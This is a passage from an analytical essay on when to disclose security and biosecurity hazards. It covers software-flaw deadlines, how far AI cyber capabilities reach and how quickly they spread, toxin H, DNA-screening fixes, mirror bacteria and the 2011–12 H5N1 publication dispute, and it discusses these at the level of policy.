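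The vendors Silvanovich consulted also objected that a strict deadline would push them to repair flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones reported by others, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Cavusoglu and colleagues' model predicts that vendors will give up in this way when repairs are expensive. Silvanovich answered both objections with the gradual schedule, which is meant to give vendors time to speed up all their repairs. This is a sensible reason to start with 60 days. The team would do well to check how many vendors meet that deadline before it moves to 30 days, since the dates it has announced do not depend on the result.

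In ITPro's report, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys argued for strictness, saying that attackers never agreed to the waiting period. That is true, but only attackers who have already found the flaw gain from the wait.

Any deadline also has to be believable. Around June 2026 VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were overdue. The extension probably protected users of those programs, but it also gives maintainers a reason to doubt the new deadline, which may be the hardest part of Anthropic's policy to enforce. Project Zero has instead removed most of its exceptions, so that a vendor gains nothing by arguing about whether a flaw counts as fixed.

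### When the patch gives the flaw away

If attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, releasing the patch quickly can leave some people worse off. Suppose attackers take 100 days on average to find a flaw on their own. A chip maker has a patch ready on day 30, but phone makers need until day 90 to include it. If the chip maker publishes the patch at once, phone users are exposed for about 64 days on average. If it shares the patch privately and everyone releases it on day 90, they are exposed for about 31. The longer period of secrecy is better in this case, even though attackers find flaws quickly.

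This works only if the phone makers learn of the repair in advance and keep it secret. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution about a flaw, and sometimes the operators of critical infrastructure. Secrecy is harder for open-source projects, because anyone can usually see their repairs before the finished update is released.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch. Silvanovich argues that waiting gives a false sense of secrecy, while Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45. VulnCheck had already taken Project Zero's side. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days but treats any published patch as public disclosure. Silvanovich gives no measurements for her estimate of zero days. Some attackers will still be slower, and a full explanation helps those attackers most.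 Anthropic's delay is therefore worth keeping where users take weeks to install a patch, unless defenders need the details to detect attacks.

Nobody knows how long users usually wait to be protected. Project Zero's log has a column for the first date a user's device was known to be protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws.

### How much of a lead early access gives

Defenders can also get a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They also report that about five months after the April announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3,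 an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back.

The British government's AI Security Institute had tried to measure such a lead in July. It tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

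A four-month lead over attackers gives defenders little time to find and repair software flaws. Suppose checking a flaw takes 30 days, repairing it takes 60 and installing the patch takes another 30. Defenders could then protect users in time only from flaws they find on the first day. A seven-month lead would give them about three months to search. Shortening the repair by a month would add another month of searching, so spending money on maintainers may help as much as keeping the model closed for longer.

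The estimate is a rough guide to the lead, which depends on the task as well as the date, and it could be wrong in either direction. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so the true gap may be smaller. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there may not carry over to a well-protected company. AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close within the estimated range. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But The Decoder reported that a joint British and American test found another open-weight model, Kimi K3, a long way behind the leading American models at building attacks.

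The gap also does not measure when attacks will begin. Some attackers can find flaws without an open model, or may get access to a closed one, and for them the lead is shorter or does not exist. Others may take months to make use of a new model. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, as is the fact that Anthropic sells a competing closed model. But the lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because victims may discover an attack late and rarely learn which tools the attacker used.

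Only defenders with access get the lead, too. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that most financial supervisors were outside the programme, and that regulators had privately pressed for its findings to be shared more widely. Anthropic then let partners share what they found. An open-weight model gives every defender the same tool, but attackers get it on the same day. Maintainers of critical open-source projects can now ask Anthropic to scan their code for free with its strongest models, but they still have to hear of the offer and find time to fix the flaws the scan finds.

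## Who has to know for a countermeasure to work

A countermeasure works only if the people who can supply it learn of the problem. A free scan, for example, protects a program only if its maintainers hear of the offer. For a flaw in a browser, only one company may need to know. For dangerous orders of synthetic DNA, the companies that make the DNA and the firms that write their screening software need to know. For an organism that nobody should build, everyone who might build one or pay for the work needs to know. How public a disclosure has to be depends largely on the size of this group.

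### When outsiders can help

In 2004 the American law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would improve the defence. Publishing a program's code may teach attackers little and bring in many people who can repair it, while publishing the position of a minefield helps the enemy and brings in nobody who can improve the defence.

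Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users need protection, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and no authority can order them to act. An army, by contrast, knows who its soldiers are and can order them to move the mines. He also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt, so its secrets don't last, but soldiers crossing a minefield cannot experiment so freely. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model uses only "high" and "low" ratings, so it identifies the easy cases but does not settle the mixed ones.

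Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, dealt with mixed cases by modelling a race. A government and a terrorist group search the same pool of weak points, the government to protect them and the terrorists to attack one. The government first decides how much general information to release, such as data on the loads carried by power lines. More information speeds up both searches. The longer the terrorists search, the better the best target they have seen, but the more likely it is that the government has already protected it. If there are *N* weak points and the government finds *g* of them a week, a terrorist group that attacks after *t* weeks can expect to do harm of:

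(1 − *gt*/*N*) × (average value of the best target seen by week *t*)

The terrorists choose the week that maximizes this, after allowing for the cost of searching. In an invented example that ignores that cost, there are 100 weak points. An attack on any of 10 of them would do 100 units of harm, and an attack on any of the other 90 would do 20.

| Information | Terrorists check per week | Government finds per week | Best week to attack | Expected harm |
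|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 2 | 2 | 10 | 74 |
| Released, government gains more | 4 | 10 | 3 | 55 |
| Released, both gain equally | 4 | 4 | 5 | 74 |
| Released, terrorists gain more | 10 | 4 | 3 | 86 |

In the second row, the release doubles the terrorists' search speed but reduces the expected harm by a quarter, because it makes the government's search five times as fast. If both speeds double, the attack comes sooner but does the same harm on average. Whether a release reduces harm therefore depends on how much it speeds up each side, and officials can't judge that by asking only whether terrorists could use the information.

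The gain in the second row depends on very fast repairs. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) assumes that the government protects a weak point perfectly as soon as it finds it. If each repair in the example took three weeks, the expected harm would be about 79 whether or not the government released the information. If each took four weeks, releasing it would raise the expected harm from 81 to 87, because the terrorists could strike just before the first repairs were finished. Outsiders who find problems quickly are therefore less useful when someone else needs a month to fix each one.

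Shapiro and Siegel think governments usually have the advantage in the search, since they can draw on universities and companies while a small underground cell has almost no capacity for research. They acknowledge that groups with safe havens, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s, did more research. Their argument is weakest when the adversary is a hostile state, which has universities of its own.

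### What attackers already know

Sometimes the government already knows the weak point and has to decide whether to reveal it. Suppose the chance that terrorists know about it is *p*. An attack would succeed with probability *a* if the government kept quiet, and with probability *b* if it disclosed the problem and people improved the defence. If disclosure tells the terrorists for certain and has no other costs, it reduces the expected harm when:

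*p* > *b*/*a*

If disclosure cuts an attack's chance of success from 80 per cent to 20, disclosure is worthwhile when terrorists are more than 25 per cent likely to know already. If disclosure cuts the chance only to 60 per cent, they must be more than 75 per cent likely to know. A good countermeasure can therefore justify revealing something terrorists probably don't know yet.

Shapiro and Siegel suggest estimating *p* by asking whether a casual observer could see the problem. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals a few blocks from the US Capitol, so discussing them tells terrorists little. If airport swabs failed to detect some explosive, an outsider would need to do a good deal of research to find out, so officials should keep quiet about it. The value of *b* depends on the target. Engineers can do little to make an aircraft survive a bomb on board, but they can often add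 a spare route to a power grid.

Disclosure can also improve a defence by embarrassing the people who have to pay for it. Many American substations rely on custom-made transformers that take months to replace, and electricity companies kept no spares because the parts rarely fail in normal use. Shapiro and Siegel report that the industry became serious about stockpiling them only after many articles had drawn attention to the problem. The companies' customers and regulators had to know about it. A private warning to the companies would have told them little, because they presumably knew how long a transformer took to build.

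### Choosing the experts in advance

Shapiro and Siegel explain that telling only the outsiders who can help is harder than it seems, because somebody has to match the information with the people who can use it. Researchers can volunteer if they know what information exists, as they do at the US Census Bureau, which publishes its survey forms but keeps the answers confidential. Otherwise officials have to choose the experts, so they need to know what expertise the problem requires and what those experts would need to see.

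The fingerprint checks at the American border show how officials can fail to share data with the people who could find a flaw. Lawrence Wein, who also wrote the milk study, and Manas Baveja analysed published data on the performance of fingerprint readers. They found a way that terrorists could exploit the system, and a change in procedure that would improve it even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The programme's managers had never considered that anyone might cheat in this way, so they had never sent the data to anyone who could have spotted the problem, and they would probably have left both men off a list of approved recipients.

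Choosing whom to tell is much easier once the weak point is known, because the right person is usually its owner. But the owner may not want to pay for a fix. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the attacks that power plants must be able to resist, it left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought the defences prohibitively expensive. The commission and the plants both knew about the danger, so more private sharing would not have changed what the plants were willing to spend.

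Shapiro and Siegel conclude that when many people are involved, selective sharing usually brings far less benefit than full openness. Their evidence comes mostly from the American government's attempts to protect infrastructure, where agencies used more than 100 kinds of "sensitive but unclassified" label and spent years trying to simplify them. It applies less to a problem that five laboratories could solve. They give the genomes of disease organisms as an example of information that helps both terrorists and companies developing vaccines. A dispute over a bacterial toxin soon showed what can happen when even a few laboratories are kept out.

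### Too few people knew: botulinum toxin "type H"

Botulinum toxin causes paralysis, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that block the toxin. A team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health found a new type of the toxin, which they named "type H", in bacteria from a baby with botulism. In 2013, researchers withheld its sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Two experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

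Other laboratories still needed the bacteria as well as the sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) used internal emails and interviews to reconstruct the laboratories' attempts to get the bacteria.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks for the strain |
| May 2012 | Officials from health, defence and law-enforcement agencies meet Arnon and ask for it again |
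| January 2013 | The federal health department writes that the findings should be published |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Government scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their finding that existing antitoxin works |

The federal agencies wanted the strain to learn whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against it. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, a biodefence official at the National Institutes of Health, wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to pursue the matter and would give up trying to address what might be a serious vulnerability if Arnon would not share a live strain. The California department at first told the media that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, but later admitted that this was wrong.

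Once the CDC had the strain, it found fairly quickly that the current antitoxin protected mice. NPR (2014) reported this that December and added that studies in nerve cells had the same result. The following June, Susan Maslanka of the CDC and her colleagues published the full results, which showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that antitoxin against type A blocked it. Food and Drug Administration scientists had released the sequence six months earlier because, as CIDRAP reports, they already knew of the CDC's preliminary results.

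The CDC therefore waited at least two years for the strain and had a useful answer within 11 months of receiving it. If it had received the strain when it first asked, it could have finished the same work by the end of 2012, well before the papers appeared, and largely removed the reason for keeping the sequence secret. Leonard Smith, an army toxin researcher and a friend of Arnon's, told NPR that his side could have "had a jump on things".

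The decision to withhold rested on the belief that no effective antitoxin existed, which no independent laboratory had been able to test. The California team had based this belief on its own tests. Maslanka suggested, offered only as a guess, that the older military antitoxin the team used might have lost some of its strength. Secrecy helped the mistake persist, because the laboratories most likely to discover it could not get the material. The time needed to develop a new antitoxin had seemed to justify withholding, but the country already had an effective antitoxin in its stockpile.

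The discoverers did not fully concede. In *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*, Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016), including Arnon, reported that existing antitoxins neutralised type H only when there was far more antitoxin than toxin, and argued for more potent ones. If they were right, a better antitoxin was still worth developing. But a stockpile that works, perhaps not very efficiently, is a much weaker reason for secrecy than having no antitoxin that works.

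### Would a few laboratories have been enough?

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the American government's biosecurity advisory board, took roughly the view that Arnon was right to keep the sequence from the public and wrong only to keep the material from other specialists. According to CIDRAP, he praised the Californians for recognising the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he thought that other laboratories could have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and that researchers could have received the sequence under a confidential agreement. Instead, somebody had to work out the sequence again. Keim also wrote that it was "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives". The emails NPR describes don't establish that Arnon had such a motive, and he seems to have sincerely feared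 misuse.

The outcome supports Keim on the antitoxin. The CDC and one university overturned the main claim without help from the public, and letting many more people read the sequence would hardly have sped up the mouse tests. Giving restricted access in 2011 would have produced nearly all of this benefit at very little risk.

It would have done less for diagnosis. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School told NPR that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests worldwide, because laboratories without it could not recognise the toxin in a patient. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, made the same objection in Scientific American. Any hospital in the world might see the next case, so a short list could not have included everyone who needed this information. The loss was probably small, because in 2016 Fan and colleagues still knew of only one strain that made the toxin. However,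 laboratories that could not recognise the toxin would not have found a second strain.

Fouchier also asked why the team had not waited until an antitoxin was ready and then published everything. One of the journal's reviewers had advised waiting a year or two, arguing that the paper had little value for medicine or defence without the sequence. A department spokesperson replied that even limited information helped doctors diagnose and treat botulism. Waiting would have been better if the team had shared the strain in the meantime. Otherwise, waiting would have removed even the public warning that led Rummel and others to ask for the material.

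Lewis and colleagues add that the worst plausible misuse of this toxin was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, since even state programmes had struggled to spread such toxins widely. They therefore think at least limited disclosure may have been better. A discoverer who believes that no countermeasure exists should send the material to somebody who can check before basing a disclosure policy on that belief. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an existing treatment works, a test takes one year and a new treatment takes five, testing the existing treatment while developing the new one reduces the average time to protection from five years to 3.8. It may also save the cost of the new treatment.

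### A small group was enough: screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. A Microsoft-led team, Wittmann and colleagues, found a weakness in this screening and published its study in *Science* in October 2025. Their handling of the weakness followed the practice for software flaws much more closely than the handling of toxin H had.

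The team first told DNA companies and the makers of screening software in confidence, and some of their specialists became co-authors. Together they spent months improving the software and distributing the fix before they published. On average, the improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that the team predicted were most likely to still work. The team tested the screening on computers and did not make the proteins to check those predictions.

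A private warning could succeed here because the defence was centralised. A screening company could update its software without telling its customers or asking millions of people to change their habits. The specialists who received the warning could also test it, so they would have caught any mistake by the discoverers early. In the toxin case, the discoverers announced the problem publicly but gave almost nobody the means to check their claim.

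The repair still let through about 3 per cent of the most worrying sequences, and it made no difference at companies that did not screen their orders. These gaps are a reason to publicise the problem, so that the remaining companies and their regulators know they have to act, but also to withhold the details from general readers. The paper did both. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, checks people who ask for the sensitive data and methods, and gives them different levels of access.

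This lets researchers outside the original group test the 97 per cent figure, which matters because the people who measured it also wrote the repair. Whether the arrangement works will depend on how many qualified people IBBIS turns away and how long the others wait. Even a well-organised vetting system would repeat the delay over toxin H if it took two years to approve a competent laboratory.

### Many people had to know: mirror life

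Some countermeasures need the cooperation of people whom nobody can list. Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought that building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not support the attempt.

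The countermeasure here is for scientists not to build mirror bacteria. Little would be lost by stopping now, while few laboratories are working towards them and no company sells anything that depends on them, but far more would be lost after another decade of grants, careers and investment. Treating an infection that immune systems fail to recognise, or removing mirror bacteria from soil, could be impossible. So even a modest chance that the warning is correct can justify acting early.

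Adamala and her colleagues called for a wide discussion among researchers, funders, governments and the public. Some of the group, including Adamala, had worked toward making mirror cells themselves before they came to think the work too dangerous. A private warning to the laboratories already working on mirror cells would have reached the people closest to making them. But it would not have reached a student who will choose a research topic in 2030, or the official who will read that student's grant application, because nobody can identify them yet. For them to avoid the danger, the warning has to become common knowledge among biologists.

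These readers also have to be convinced. A scientist asked to give up a promising project will want to see the evidence, much as Rummel and other botulinum specialists refused to accept a new toxin type they could not examine. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the short article on mirror life. Announcing that mirror life was dangerous without giving the reasons would probably have persuaded few sceptics and made some of them curious.

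The strongest argument against publishing is that it may give somebody the idea. A hostile government that had never considered mirror bacteria now knows that experts fear them, much as the treaty against biological weapons once drew Japan's interest to such weapons. In the formula for what publication adds to an attacker's abilities, *p* is close to zero for now because nobody can build the organism. It will rise as the technology improves, and nobody will be able to withdraw the warning then. Publication removes the reason for trying from well-meaning scientists who would otherwise build the organism without realising the risk, so it looks better if they are the main danger than if a patient state is. Work towards mirror cells was already under way in open science, so the danger from well-meaning scientists was nearer. A state would also find the route much easier if unsuspecting scientists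 had developed the methods first.

Another objection is that the alarm could spread to useful research. Single mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her colleagues did not ask scientists to stop making such molecules, but the same techniques can be steps towards a mirror cell, so somebody has to decide where the permitted work ends. Scientists discussed this at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. If work stops just before a complete cell, very little research is lost, but anyone who ignores the agreement has only a short step left to take. Stopping much earlier would leave them more to do, but would also give up more medicine.

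Abstaining also differs from a patch because it has to continue indefinitely. A vendor repairs a flaw once, but scientists must keep refraining from building mirror bacteria, including those who join the field after the first warnings are forgotten. Awareness can start the countermeasure quickly, but maintaining it will probably also take rules on funding and on the supply of key materials.

### What restricted access costs

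Restricted access worked for DNA screening and would have settled the main question about toxin H. But somebody has to decide who gets access, and in California that was Arnon, who discovered the toxin. Rummel says that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon told him to search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Even if Arnon was right to worry about Iran, that was a poor reason to refuse a German laboratory that could have signed an agreement. The journal's editors had expected him to share the material with reputable scientists but could not make him do so.

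Keim proposed that a third party without a stake in the research should hold such data, or that secrecy should end on a fixed date. Either would reduce the harm from a discoverer who is too cautious or who would rather not help competitors. But a third party would need funding for as long as the data stay dangerous, and enough expertise to tell a good request from a bad one. Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor and member of the biosecurity advisory board, told NPR in 2014 that journals were making these decisions ad hoc and lacked the expertise. He and other editors wanted a national board to advise them, though he did not know how scientists who needed withheld information would get it. The plan to redact two influenza papers had run into the same problem two years earlier.

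Every additional recipient may also leak the information. Suppose each laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of finding a solution and a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the information, which must stay secret for three years.

| Laboratories told | Chance that at least one finds a solution | Chance of a leak within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 45% |

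Going from five laboratories to ten raises the chance of a solution by 22 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 12. Going from ten to twenty raises the chance of a solution by only 10 points and the chance of a leak by 19. The best number depends on which laboratories they are, but a short list of very good ones will often be better than a long list. These figures also apply only if whoever draws up the list can recognise a good laboratory, which the managers of the border fingerprint system could not have done.

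Information can leak even when scientists are careful. Arnon pointed out that anyone could ask for the sequence under California's public records law. He also feared hackers, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives. Such precautions make a secret harder to share with the people who should have it.

The people denied information are often defenders who need it. One local official who answered Shapiro and Siegel's survey frequently could not get the specific information he or she needed to plan for emergencies, and doubted that withholding it would discourage a terrorist. This is only one person's complaint, and officials who were content with the system had less reason to respond. But missing details can hurt an emergency planner more than a terrorist, because the planner needs to know about every weak point and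 the terrorist has to find only one.

Finally, a partial announcement can show attackers where to look. The developers of the Firefox browser used to keep reports of security flaws private but publish the repairs, each labelled with the number of its report. An attacker who looked up the number and found the report locked could conclude that the repair was worth studying. Sharing the repairs only with trusted testers until the update was ready would have revealed less.

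For more than a year after the announcement about toxin H, the public record wrongly described a poison that no available antitoxin could stop, which would have appealed to a terrorist. The news that the stockpiled antitoxin worked would have made the toxin less attractive as a weapon, and it contained nothing that an attacker could use. That news came late largely because the CDC did not receive the strain until three months after the announcement and could not begin its tests before then.

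## The H5N1 papers and the decision to publish them

The discoverers of toxin H kept their material from other specialists. In the dispute over two H5N1 influenza studies, a national board wanted other specialists to have the details. Both research groups reluctantly agreed, but nobody found a practical and lawful way to share the details.

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that began infecting people in 1997, when it killed 6 of 18 known patients. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases by February 2013, of which 364 (59 per cent) were fatal. The true fatality rate may have been lower, since doctors may never see people with mild infections. Lewis and colleagues put the fatality rate of the 1918 influenza, which killed at least 50 million people, at 2.5 per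 cent. Nearly all the H5N1 patients had caught the virus from poultry. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could.

In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel which research on bird flu mattered most. The panel's priorities included experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread between people, and the NIH funded several such projects. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Robert Webster, a member of the panel, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". The funders had about five years to plan how to publish a successful result, but they did not do so.

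### What the two groups found

The two groups worked separately and used different methods, but both produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Influenza in ferrets resembles the human disease in some respects, so the results suggested that H5N1 could become able to spread among people. They did not show how likely this was to happen in nature, or that these particular viruses would spread among people.

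Kawaoka's group had worked with a less virulent virus. It did not kill the ferrets, and the group found that existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less easily than seasonal influenza and caused milder disease, according to the Congressional Research Service. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who reviewed the paper for the government, saw no data that convinced him it was less virulent than the natural strain it came from.

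### The vote to withhold the details

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the press picked up his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

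The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board consists of outside experts and has no power over journals. Its members spent more than five weeks on the review, including over 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December and promised to set up secure access to the omitted details for people with a legitimate need.

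The board was unanimous. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), it said the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. Arturo Casadevall, a board member, was at first very uncomfortable with removing information, but the expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat.

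The board proposed being fully open about the existence of the danger while restricting access to the method, a plan that depended on the promised access system. In a statement quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, the editors of *Science* immediately said that their response would depend heavily on a written, transparent plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

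| Date | Decision | What it meant for openness |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier speaks in Malta | Other specialists learn the result and the outline of the work |
| 21 November 2011 | NSABB votes, and the government announces the advice on 20 December | Conclusions for everyone, details for approved recipients |
| 20 January 2012 | Influenza researchers announce a 60-day pause | Some experiments stop, and the papers remain unpublished |
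| 16–17 February 2012 | WHO holds a meeting in Geneva | Full publication, after a delay |
| 30 March 2012 | NSABB reverses its advice | Full publication, with changes to Fouchier's paper |
| 20 April 2012 | The American government accepts the new advice | The journals may go ahead, but the Dutch review continues |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature* and then *Science* publish | Details available to everyone |
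| January 2013 | Researchers end the pause | Experiments may resume where governments allow them |

### The WHO meeting and the reversal

The pause covered experiments that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and any work with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to it so that governments and scientists could discuss what to do.

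In February the WHO brought together 22 people, most of them influenza researchers, who read the full and the shortened papers under tight security. They preferred full publication on public health grounds, but first wanted a plan to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security of the work. They agreed that publishing shortened papers was "not viable", because the information was urgently needed for public health and nobody could quickly create a system to share the omitted details.

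The two researchers also explained at the meeting that their viruses were not necessarily lethal to the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. After the researchers revised both papers, the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

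The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought the data could help with monitoring the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation against influenza. The six dissenters thought the viruses in Fouchier's paper seemed as pathogenic as the natural strain, so the paper would directly help someone to misuse the work. They also doubted that health officials could use the data soon.

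The twelve members and the six disagreed about a fact that an experiment might have helped to settle. But the pause prevented further tests on the viruses, and such tests would have carried their own risks. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that even the twelve were uneasy about the uncertainty. Relman complained that he had too little time to assess new data that other scientists had not yet reviewed.

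Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, wrote to the NIH after the meeting that the presentations had been one-sided in favour of publication. Amy Patterson, who directed the board's work at the NIH, disagreed. The NIH had paid for both studies, and it managed the board reviewing them and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the thought of offending the funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. The WHO group had an interest too, because influenza researchers would use the data.

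The votes are also poor evidence of which policy the board thought best. At the March meeting Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told members that a system for selective access could not be set up quickly, so they had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing. Imperiale said in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the board had been told the same about sharing with "only some people and not others". Keim and several other members still preferred controlled access.

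Losing the option of restricted access could change the result of a vote even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten of the 18 voters preferred restricted access but would choose full publication over none, six preferred restricted access but would choose no publication over full, and two preferred full publication. Restricted access would then beat full publication by 16 votes to 2. If restricted access were unavailable, full publication would beat no publication by 12 votes to 6.

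Some members probably did change their minds, since the board had new information about the viruses. Collins's public statement in April gave only the reasons related to risks and benefits. Ken Berns, another member, was blunter in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

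### Why the middle course failed

The WHO group asked what criteria would determine who could see the details, which organisation would apply them, and how it would send the information securely and keep it confidential, but nobody had answers. One of the studies came from the Netherlands and both journals had readers worldwide, so an American agency could not draw up the list of recipients on its own. The recipients would have included public health laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating, as well as a few well-known research groups.

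The law made it harder to limit access to the papers. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 had been to keep the results of basic research either open or classified, with nothing in between. Classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in ordinary laboratories and had already discussed it. Export rules also cover information that could help someone make weapons, and they normally exempt basic research only if the researchers share it openly. Both groups lost this exemption when they agreed to limit access, and so came under the export rules of the United States and the Netherlands.

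The attempt to share the details selectively had therefore made them harder to share with anyone abroad. Even the board needed special export licences before foreign experts at its March meeting could read the revised papers, and those experts had to return their paper copies. Collins also told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries were an obstacle. A health ministry that received the details in confidence might have to release them to anyone who asked.

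Under these rules, the Dutch government told Fouchier in April 2012 that he needed a licence to publish and could otherwise face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing?*. At a meeting in London early that month, days after the American board had recommended publishing his results, he could not discuss them in detail. Fouchier considered his work exempt and first said he would ignore the licence requirement, but he later applied for a licence and received one.

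Restricting access also threatened an international agreement on sharing influenza viruses. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had adopted a framework under which countries share virus samples and receive some of the benefits of the research. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could take a restricted paper as a sign that rich countries would keep the benefits. If those officials then stopped sending samples, the harm to public health might continue after the dispute ended.

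Finally, scientists outside both laboratories already knew some of the methods and results, and Fouchier had spoken about his work in Malta. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who opposed funding the research at all, said that much of the information was public and the rest was likely to leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The WHO group said that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed, because the methods were not new.

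These points weaken the case for withholding but don't refute it. A scientist who can reconstruct a method may still need months, and a less skilled attacker may fail. Engel-Glatter argues in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu* that withholding the methods does not reduce the threat, because repeating such work also takes practical skill that can't be learned from a paper. If so, removing the details would have hindered only attackers with enough skill to follow the papers but not enough to fill the gaps. That group was probably small, but nobody measured it, and even one such attacker could matter if the result were a pandemic.

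### A channel has to exist before it is needed

On 20 December 2011 the government promised a system for restricted access, but there was still none when the board met 100 days later. Governments could have done much of the work before there was a paper to argue over, by agreeing on who qualified, arranging export licences and finding an organisation to check applicants.

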